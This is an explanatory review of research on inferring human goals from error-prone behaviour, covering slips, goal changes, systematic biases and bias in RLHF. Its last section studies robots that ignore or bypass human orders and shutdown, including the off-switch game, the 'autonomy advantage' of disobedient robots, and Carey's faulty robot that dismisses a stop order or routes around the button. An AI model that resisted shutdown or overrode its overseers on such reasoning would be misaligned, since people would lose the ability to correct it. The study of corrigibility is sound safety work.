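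Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense if the game were slower. A software assistant used a slower model of the game to infer where a player expected the craft to go next, then chose the thruster that would take it there at the game's real speed. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (both p < 0.0001). Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

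This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it is less clear that they were right. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The method assumes beliefs stay the same, so it suits someone with a fixed misunderstanding better than someone who is still learning.

People's beliefs often change because they see new things and forget old ones. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind (2024)* gives a general formula in which the observer infers the goal together with the whole history of the person's beliefs. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so in practice the observer needs some account of how beliefs change.

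Zhu and colleagues model forgetting with a simulated navigator. Its task is to look at an object in a side room, then walk to the end of the corridor that has a matching object. At every step, it has probability θ of losing each memory of an object it has seen. It works out what to believe from its remaining memories, then acts sensibly on that belief.

With perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent looks once and goes to the right place. At θ = 0.4, it looks several times before setting off. At θ = 0.7, it sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it guesses without looking. An observer that considered only the two ends of the corridor as goals would find the return trip at θ = 0.7 hard to explain, much like the step back in the kitchen.

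The observer keeps several possible values of the forgetting rate θ and, for each one, several guesses about what the navigator currently remembers. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the combinations that predicted it. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. Similar rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, took longer to tell apart because they can produce the same actions.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the navigator of what it had seen, or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant rarely interrupted navigators with good memories. It gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and mostly gave directions when θ was 0.9 or more, since those navigators would have forgotten a reminder at once. The navigators were all simulated and forgot exactly as the assistant assumed. Real forgetting is more complicated, and nobody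 has yet tested the method on it.

### Aiming at one thing and hitting another

A slip differs from the other mistakes because the person usually notices it straight away. Surendran and Wagner (2022), in *That was not what I was aiming at!*, used people's reactions to work out what they had meant to do. Ten people threw balls at a grid of nine squares while an experimenter called out which square to aim for. Of the 1,227 throws, 47% missed the intended square. Earlier studies of the same task had left such throws out, so researchers could treat the square the ball hit as the intended one.

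The system first uses the early part of the ball's flight to predict which square it will hit. It then analyses about a second of video of the thrower's face to estimate whether the throw went as intended. If so, it takes the predicted square as the target, and if not, it picks the most likely alternative from a record of past misses. For example, someone who hits the top right square was almost certainly not aiming at the bottom left.

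When the system was given the information that a throw had missed and which square it had hit, it used this record to identify the intended square 45% of the time, compared with 11% when it treated all the alternatives as equally likely. With records of each person's own misses, it was right only 37% of the time, probably because there were too few throws per person.

Using video alone, the full system identified the intended square 25% of the time with the best camera position. Guessing would be right 11% of the time, and two people who watched the same kind of video were right 33% of the time. The system's weakest stage was predicting where the ball would land, which it got right 34% of the time. In video shot from the front, it was better than the two people at telling from a thrower's reaction whether the throw had missed, though neither the system nor the people were very reliable.

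A robot that could already see the outcome would avoid the weakest stage. If the person in the kitchen steps right and then looks annoyed, the annoyance gives the robot evidence of a slip that the step alone doesn't provide. But the reaction comes too late to help a robot that has to get out of the way first. Surendran and Wagner also expect little visible reaction in easy tasks, where people are sure of the outcome.

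### When the person changes their mind

The simplest way to allow for a new goal is to give the person a small chance of switching goals before each step, as Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model did. *Agents and Devices (2018)* uses a chance of 1/(t + 1) at time t, so a switch becomes less likely over time, with a 5% chance at the 19th step.

Suppose the kitchen observer is sure that the person wanted the kettle a moment ago, and assumes a 5% chance that they change goals before each step. If the person now steps right, the probability that they have switched to coffee is 27% at β = 1 and more than 95% at β = 3. An observer who overestimates the person's precision will therefore mistake many slips for changes of goal.

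Longer tasks are harder still, because a new goal can make some earlier actions irrelevant but not others. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad can still use them if they decide to make a stew instead. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot and a person who take turns to cook. The robot has a list of recipes and many possible sequences of actions for making each one.

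One robot that watches a person make a recipe keeps several candidate sequences of the person's past actions that might still matter. When the person does something new, the robot adds that action to every candidate. If at least one candidate then fits a known way of making some recipe, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none fits, it concludes that the person has changed goals.

The robot then removes the person's earlier actions, starting with those used in the fewest recipes, until the remaining ones and the latest action fit a single recipe. For example, if someone making a salad suddenly picks up chocolate, the robot discards actions that only a salad would need and looks for recipes that use chocolate and as much of the earlier work as possible. It keeps up to three of the resulting action sequences because it can't be sure which is right.

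The robot prefers actions that contribute to the largest number of plausible recipes. This is useful whichever recipe the person has in mind. It also makes the person's next action more informative, because no action can be repeated and the steps left to the person belong to fewer recipes. In the kitchen, the robot could fetch a mug, which both tea and coffee require, and leave the person to go to the kettle or the coffee machine.

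### Cooking with 30 recipes

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on all 870 ways of starting one of 30 recipes and switching to another. The simulated person either kept one goal, switched once without making mistakes, or switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. They mainly compared the robot's method with a recursive Bayesian method, which gives each goal a chance of changing into another but relies mostly on the latest action. They also compared it with two methods designed to make the person reveal their goal, both of which assume the goal is fixed.

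When the person never switched goals, the new method and the recursive Bayesian one both stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through, earlier than the two fixed-goal methods. When the person did switch, the new method found the new goal sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps than the other three, including when the person made mistakes.

Several differences between the methods could explain this improvement. The new method keeps a longer record of the person's actions than the recursive Bayesian one, and it chooses the robot's actions to be informative, while the recursive Bayesian method relies on observation alone. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from detecting switches. Ghose and colleagues also tried both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher started a berry smoothie, then switched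 to a fruit parfait by putting yoghurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, but the recursive Bayesian one had difficulty until the last step. This was a single demonstration, and the researcher made no mistakes in it.

### A slip that looks like a switch

The rule for declaring a change of goal doesn't account for mistakes. It checks only whether an action fits a known recipe, so it treats a cook who picks up chocolate by accident the same as one who has decided to make a dessert. The perfect-agent model has a similar flaw.

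Such slips would be common in these tests. A typical task took about 29 steps, shared between the robot and the person. A person who takes 14 of them, with a 10% chance of a mistake at each, has a 77% chance of making at least one. Not every mistake would trigger a false alarm, because some wrong actions happen to fit the recipe.

When the robot mistakes a slip for a change of goal, it can discard any earlier action but always keeps the latest one, so it looks for recipes that contain chocolate. If the person then goes back to the salad, these recipes will probably stop fitting. The robot then declares a second switch and can drop the chocolate, but it may already have fetched the wrong ingredients. The good results with error-prone cooks suggest that this did only modest harm on average. However, Ghose and colleagues measured correct guesses and wasted steps, not how often the robot declared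 a switch that had not happened.

The opposite error, missing a change of goal, is less serious. If the person switches from salad to stew while chopping vegetables, the robot won't detect the switch until they do something no salad needs, but its help remains useful until then. A recipe missing from the robot's list causes more trouble, because the robot will infer a switch and then choose the wrong dish.

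The later paper *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general way to measure how informative a moment is. For each situation, the measure adds up how much the person's likely actions differ between every pair of goals. At β = 1, the kitchen's two goals differ by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the person's next step will reveal a lot. In a corridor where both goals require walking straight ahead, the difference would be close to 0. The robot plans its own actions to bring the person to places where the difference is large. This method assumes that the person never changes goal during a task, so it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. But the same measure could help a robot that is unsure whether it has just seen a slip.

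Such a robot could also wait for one more action before it infers a switch. In the kitchen at β = 1, one step right made a switch to coffee 27% likely. A second step right would raise that probability to 75%, while a step back left would lower it to 5%. While it waits, the robot could fetch a mug, which would help whether or not the person had switched.

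## What if human errors are systematic rather than random?

Suppose the person wants tea every morning, but someone keeps a tin of biscuits beside the coffee machine. Each morning the person means to go straight to the kettle but gives in to the biscuits and steps right. After the first day, an observer at β = 1 is 88% sure that the coffee machine is the goal. After five days, the observer puts the probability that the goal is the kettle at about 1 in 19,000.

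Random mistakes cancel out over time because the person's correct steps outnumber them. But if the person keeps making the same mistake, each repetition adds evidence for the wrong goal, so the observer becomes more confident in that goal as data accumulates.

Assuming a lower β slows this down but doesn't stop it. At β = 0.5, the observer is still 99% sure after five mornings that the goal is the coffee machine. Inferring β doesn't help either, because it misses mistakes that look like progress towards another goal. If the observer starts out considering β = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely, then after five steps to the right it is 99.7% sure that the goal is the coffee machine and gives β = 0 a probability of 0.6%.

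*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. People know that students underestimate how long papers take, so they infer that this one wanted to finish earlier. A model of random error treats underestimates and overestimates as equally likely, so it gives no reason to infer that the student wanted to finish earlier rather than even later.

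### When a mistake is a habit

The Boltzmann model treats each choice a person makes as independent of their earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the destination and the length of each route, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence.

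Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions or journeys:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following it. The person probably has a good policy but may have a bad one, and tends to stick to it either way. Each action the observer sees is therefore evidence about the person's policy and what they will do next.

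The kitchen example can illustrate a simplified version. Suppose someone who wants the kettle chooses one habit, going left, right or back, with the usual probabilities at β = 1. They then follow that habit 90% of the time and otherwise make one of the other two moves. After two steps right, the observer puts the chance of a third at 88%, whereas the plain Boltzmann model keeps it at 12%. Five steps right also count as roughly one piece of evidence about the goal, because they reflect one choice of habit, so belief in the coffee machine stops at 88% however many mornings go by. That belief is still wrong for the person with the biscuits, but other evidence can correct it.

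Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction using recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They gave the model the game's actual objective and left goal inference to future work. In all three layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate a separate set of human players, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

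They also trained software partners using each model and paired them with a simulated human. Partners trained with the new model consistently scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, so the higher scores did not depend on adapting to the individual.

### Building biases into the Bellman equation

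A habit model allows for consistent errors without predicting which ones people are likely to make. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled specific biases by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s,a,s′) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The reward r now depends on the action and the next state as well as the current one. A perfect planner starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Each part of the equation offers a way to go wrong:

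| Part of the equation | Alteration | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition function T | Make likely outcomes even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Transition function T | Shift probability towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Compress large rewards and weight losses differently from gains | Loss aversion |
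| Sum of present and future reward | Count mainly the best moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or stop planning after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, since an experimenter can't know a real person's true reward function. In 20 small random environments, an observer used Bayes' rule to choose between 64 reward functions. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. The kitchen observer starts at even odds, which is a log loss of 0.69. After five mornings of biscuits, its log loss is 9.9, much worse than if it had learned nothing.

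When an observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person took a small reward nearby because they could not see a larger one farther off. The observer, assuming Boltzmann noise, inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

Surprisingly, when the observer knew the person's bias exactly, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In the grid world, a rational person always took the long way round a hole to a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward if it was worth anything, so the observer could infer its value from the person's path.

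A driving simulation produced the same effect. The observer had to choose between four sets of preferences, so its log loss started at 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them reduced the log loss by only 0.004. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them reduced the loss by 0.696, about half.

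Even ordinary Boltzmann noise can make a person's actions more informative than perfect choices would be. A flawless person who wants the kettle never steps right, so the observer can't learn whether stepping right would lose them 2 points or 20. If the person occasionally steps right by mistake, the observer can infer the size of the loss from how often they do it. In the random environments, with 30 observed steps, every bias except loss aversion helped the observer at one or more strengths.

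To benefit in this way, the observer needs a precise model of the bias, but a rougher model can still outperform the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough without knowing its strength, and a model of either kind of short-sightedness could be used for the other. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but have not tested this with real people.

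### Can behaviour separate wants from failings?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer that doesn't know a person's bias can't learn it from behaviour alone, however much it sees. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only that behaviour, p(R).

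Someone who always steps left may want the kettle and always choose the best move, with Q-values of 0 for left and −2 and −4 for the other two moves. Or the values may be 0, 2 and 4, and they always choose the worst. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act identically in every situation, so watching the person for longer, or in other rooms, can't show which they are.

Adding noise doesn't change this. A person with β = 1 and the kettle's Q-values makes each move with the same probability as a person with β = −1 and those Q-values with their signs reversed. If β can be negative, an observer can't tell from the choices whether the person likes tea. Requiring β to be zero or more is an assumption about people that the observer did not get from watching them, though it seems too obvious to mention.

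Other pairs of reward function and planner fit equally well. The person may have no preferences and a planner that always produces "left". Or they may get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and nothing for anything else, in which case they never make mistakes. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running p on R reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair with no preferences is almost that simple, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair adds little more than two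 minus signs, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

They also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the sign reversal alone is a serious problem, because a robot that maximised −R would do the worst thing possible. Measures of simplicity that also count computing time don't solve the problem.

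People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Their result shows that an observer needs some such assumptions, but not how strong they must be.

### Assumptions that break the tie

One modest assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out a person who acts perfectly against their own goals, but it doesn't settle whether someone who eats biscuits is weak-willed or simply likes them.

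Another approach is to watch people do tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did to infer false beliefs. If someone is asked to fetch the kettle but still stops at the biscuit tin, the observer has evidence of a bias. The observer has to assume that the person was trying to do as asked, and that they have the same bias when nobody has set them a task.

The observer might also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below half, she wants Bob to win. This works only if the observer knows what each part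 of the procedure stands for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for labelled computer code.

Shah and colleagues tested the first two assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, then worked backwards through it to find the reward function. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids and were either optimal or had one of five biases, each with and without Boltzmann noise. Two of the biases concerned temptation. A "naive" person didn't foresee that a small reward on the way would tempt them, and stopped at it. A "sophisticated" person knew they would give in, so they avoided the small reward by taking a longer and more dangerous route.

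The table gives the reward that a robot would earn by acting on what the learner inferred, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all 12 kinds of people:

| How the learner modelled the person's planning | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it along with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
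| Learned it along with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the optimal starting point, the learner predicted people's actions better (72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% with the starting point), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that an observer has understood what someone wants.

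Learning the planner also introduced approximation errors. For an optimal person, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1%, about ten points more than the best neural network. Without noise, the exact calculation also earned at least 96% for four of the five biases, so the network's approximations often did more harm than ignoring the bias. The exact calculation did badly with noisy people, though, earning only 8.7% for one with Boltzmann noise and no other bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until such networks improve, designers will need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. Their learners had 8,000 demonstrations from simulated people who planned the same way in every task, which real people may not do.

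### Which wrong models still give usable rewards?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors an observer can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study a learner that has unlimited data and can choose any reward function. They ask whether acting optimally on the learned reward would also be optimal for the person.

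A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can still identify the best action if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. The mistakes can follow any pattern. For example, someone who wants the kettle might step left 50% of the time, back 40% and right 10%. A person who followed the Boltzmann model with the kitchen's Q-values would not move in these proportions, but the learner would still find that left is best. The person with the biscuits doesn't meet the condition because their most frequent move is the wrong one.

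A stricter test is whether the learned reward ranks every behaviour correctly, including the suboptimal ones. The Boltzmann model still passes this test when its β is wrong, but fails with any other error. The ranking matters when a robot can't achieve the best outcome and has to choose the least bad alternative.

The guarantee depends on the learner being able to choose a reward function that fits, which the kitchen observer can't do. Suppose someone wants the kettle and steps left 40% of the time, right 35% and back 25%. Left is their most frequent move, but at β = 1 each visit shifts the log-odds by an average of 0.12 towards the coffee machine, so the observer eventually becomes certain of the wrong goal.

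Even a free learner loses the guarantee if it has the wrong transition function, and so misunderstands what the person's actions do. That result requires the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal behaviour, so it leaves open whether a small error has only a small effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Skalse and Abate measure these errors using a distance between reward functions that is zero only when their rankings agree. Comparing the functions' values directly would be misleading, because two functions with tiny values can be almost equal and still rank everything in opposite orders.

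### Biased choices in language model training

RLHF uses the Boltzmann model with only two options. The probability that a person prefers a language model's answer A to its answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the usual formula with the numerator and denominator divided by exp(βr(A)). At β = 1, people should choose the better of two answers 88% of the time when it is 2 points better. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

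Systematic errors mislead a reward model here too, as in the kitchen example. Psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three out of four people choose the wrong answer, a reward model with β = 1 scores it 1.1 points higher than the right one. Asking more people makes that figure more precise but does not correct the error. Changing β for all comparisons at once changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher.

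In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the person's choice. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before β drops much, and k sets how sharply it drops. D depends on both the question and the answer the person chose, so someone who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

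When the two answers have nearly equal scores, each choice changes the difference between them in proportion to its β. If there are three biased choices for every sound one, the correct answer therefore wins only if sound choices have more than three times the β of biased ones.

Horter and colleagues tested systematic errors with questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases and simulated choices that favoured the biased answer by three to one. Before training on these choices, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while the new method raised it to 67.6%. Other fixed values of β, and random values, produced results about as poor as fixing it at 1. The new method still reached 53.5% when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by five to one.

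The gain in accuracy over a fixed β depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one.

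In this method, the judge supplies the normative assumption by deciding which choices don't reflect what people really want. That is easy to defend for the Linda question, which has a right answer, but harder when people prefer a flattering or reassuring reply, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They mainly compared the method with other ways of setting β, so their results don't show how much better it is than training directly on the judge's opinions.

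### Someone who is still learning

Some systematic errors fade as people learn what they like. A person trying out film genres may watch several comedies before finding that they prefer thrillers, and a recommendation system that treats every choice as well informed will overestimate how much they like comedy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning their own preferences.

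The first assumption is only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by treating the person's latest action as the best one. In the simplest case, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 point more than the person's. But the observer may never learn how the person ranks the other actions. Someone who always steps left meets the assumption whether stepping right would be much worse for them or just as good.

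The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann model and their estimates of the rewards gradually approach the truth. It counts how often they take each action and recovers the differences in reward from the logarithms:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × log(frequency of A / frequency of B)

In the record of 100 kitchen visits, the person stepped left 87 times, right 11 times and back twice. From these counts, this method estimates a gap of 2.07 between left and right and 3.77 between left and back, compared with true values of 2 and 4. If the person is still learning, their early choices distort the frequencies, but later choices gradually outnumber them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns quickly enough.

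Their limit on the error is loosest when the person rarely takes some action. For someone who wants the kettle and goes back only 1.6% of the time, it is about 60 times looser than if it reflected only the observer's uncertainty about the frequencies. The method also requires a known β, and the proofs assume the person's estimates eventually become correct, so they don't cover someone who still gives in to the biscuits after years of regretting it.

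## Should a robot follow an order that looks like a mistake?

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to make tea and the person tells it to stop. The person may have made a mistake, such as thinking a full kettle is empty. Or the robot may have the wrong goal, because the person wants coffee. Unlike a push on the robot's arm, an order works only if the robot carries it out. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to ignore the order, since, in Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

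### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
- wait, and let the person either allow the action (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0);
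- switch itself off (worth 0).

Suppose making tea is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, the person judges the action wrongly with probability ε. The robot then gains 1 point when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 1 point when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake:

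0.6 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × ε = 0.6 − ε

The robot therefore gains by deferring as long as ε is below 0.4. At ε = 0.1, deferring is worth 0.5. If the person then orders the robot to stop, the probability that the action was good falls from 60% to 14%:

P(good | stop) = 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.14

The robot should stop, because carrying on would now lose 0.71 points on average. It would have acted, however, if nobody had been there to ask.

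More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, deferring is worth p − ε and acting is worth 2p − 1. Deferring is better than acting when ε is less than 1 − p, which means that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A more confident robot therefore needs a more reliable person:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Deferring beats acting if ε is below | Belief after an order to stop, at ε = 0.1 | Better response |
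|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 14% | Stop |
| 80% | 0.20 | 31% | Stop |
| 95% | 0.05 | 68% | Carry on |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% | Carry on |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision is free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. But a robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of human error is a reason to bypass them. Sometimes that is sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

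They also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann model and allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) In the tea example, β = 1 gives an ε of 0.27, and deferring stops being worthwhile when β falls below about 0.41. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

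The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the corrections happened at random, as when lightning cuts the power. The robot therefore has the most reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person is discerning.

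In simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain asks too often to be useful. Too little uncertainty is more dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

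The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore argues that deference depends on where the robot gets its information as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is.

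### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

A robot that receives many orders can use them to learn what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that follows every order. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward that the learning robot earns, on average, over the one that always obeys.

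Suppose the Q-values are the usual ones, β = 1, and someone who wants the kettle steers the kitchen robot by ordering it left, right or back. If the first order is to go right, the robot assigns an 88% probability to the person wanting coffee, so it obeys. If the same order comes after four orders to go left, the robot still assigns a 99.8% probability to the kettle, so it treats the order as a slip and goes left.

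The robot never obeys an order to go back, because going back is not the best move for either goal. It therefore obeys 98% of this person's first orders. Once it is sure that the goal is the kettle, it always goes left, which matches only 87% of their orders. Its autonomy advantage is then 0.30 points per order, the average number of points the person's mistakes would have lost.

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences does better than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one. The advantage is eventually larger when the person errs more often, but it takes longer to appear because the robot learns less from each order.

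### Getting β wrong

Milli and colleagues recommend a simpler robot that estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood. It represents these preferences as weights on the features of each action, and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable, without using a prior. The inferred weights scale up or down to compensate for a wrong β, so the best action stays the same.

A robot that uses a prior lacks this protection, because β determines how much weight it gives an order relative to that prior. Suppose the kitchen robot starts out 90% sure that the person wants the kettle and receives an order to go right. If it assumes β = 1, someone who wants coffee is about 7.2 times as likely to give that order as someone who wants the kettle (0.844 against 0.117), so its belief in the coffee machine rises to only 44% and it goes left. If it assumes β = 3, that belief rises to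 98%, so it obeys.

The maximum-likelihood robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on inferred preferences. If some set of weights makes the ordered action best, scaling up those weights brings the probability of the order closer to 1. The estimated weights therefore favour the order, provided the designer allows large enough values. Milli and colleagues regard this as giving the person the benefit of the doubt.

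### Missing features and extra ones

Errors in the list of features matter more. In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood robot either too few features or too many. A robot missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. A robot with irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list. It still did better than it would have by following every order, and eventually gained the full autonomy advantage.

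The paper concludes that designers should include too many features rather than too few. However, its simulation drew the value of each feature independently, so an irrelevant feature could not consistently vary with a relevant one. With real objects, the two can vary together. For example, when people guided a robot arm away from their bodies, they also happened to steer it away from a laptop.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proposes that the robot follow every order for an initial period to detect whether its model is missing features. For each order, the robot also calculates what it would have done if that order had been its first. With the right features, a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always have obeyed, provided that people rarely give orders that no preferences could justify. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps following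 orders indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of the person's preferences.

In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. In the kitchen, the test would work for someone who keeps sending the robot back for their glasses. Neither known goal justifies the order, so the robot would fail every check and remain obedient. But the test would miss the problem if someone keeps sending the robot right because they can't resist the biscuits. Those orders perfectly fit the goal of reaching the coffee machine, and behaviour alone can't show whether they reflect a preference or a failing.

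### A robot that is sure of the wrong goal

A shutdown order matters most when something has gone wrong with the robot, possibly including the model it uses to interpret the order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) bases an objection on this point. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot and a person share a reward function that only the person knows.

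In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one. Depending on the person's preferences, the risky option is worth either 2 points or −50, with even odds. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 points or 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases, the error is present and the risky option is really worth −50, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the average score is negative overall.

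Carey then lets the person order a shutdown after the robot has chosen the risky option but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order. According to its reward function, carrying on is better than shutting down under either set of preferences, so neither explains the order well. Because the order is equally unlikely under both, the robot keeps its beliefs unchanged and dismisses the order as human error.

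If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point from a working robot and nothing from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route to the risky outcome that avoids the button, the faulty robot will take it.

Carey considers two ways of paying the robot to accept shutdown:

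- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so it achieves nothing.
- A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose works if avoiding the button has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

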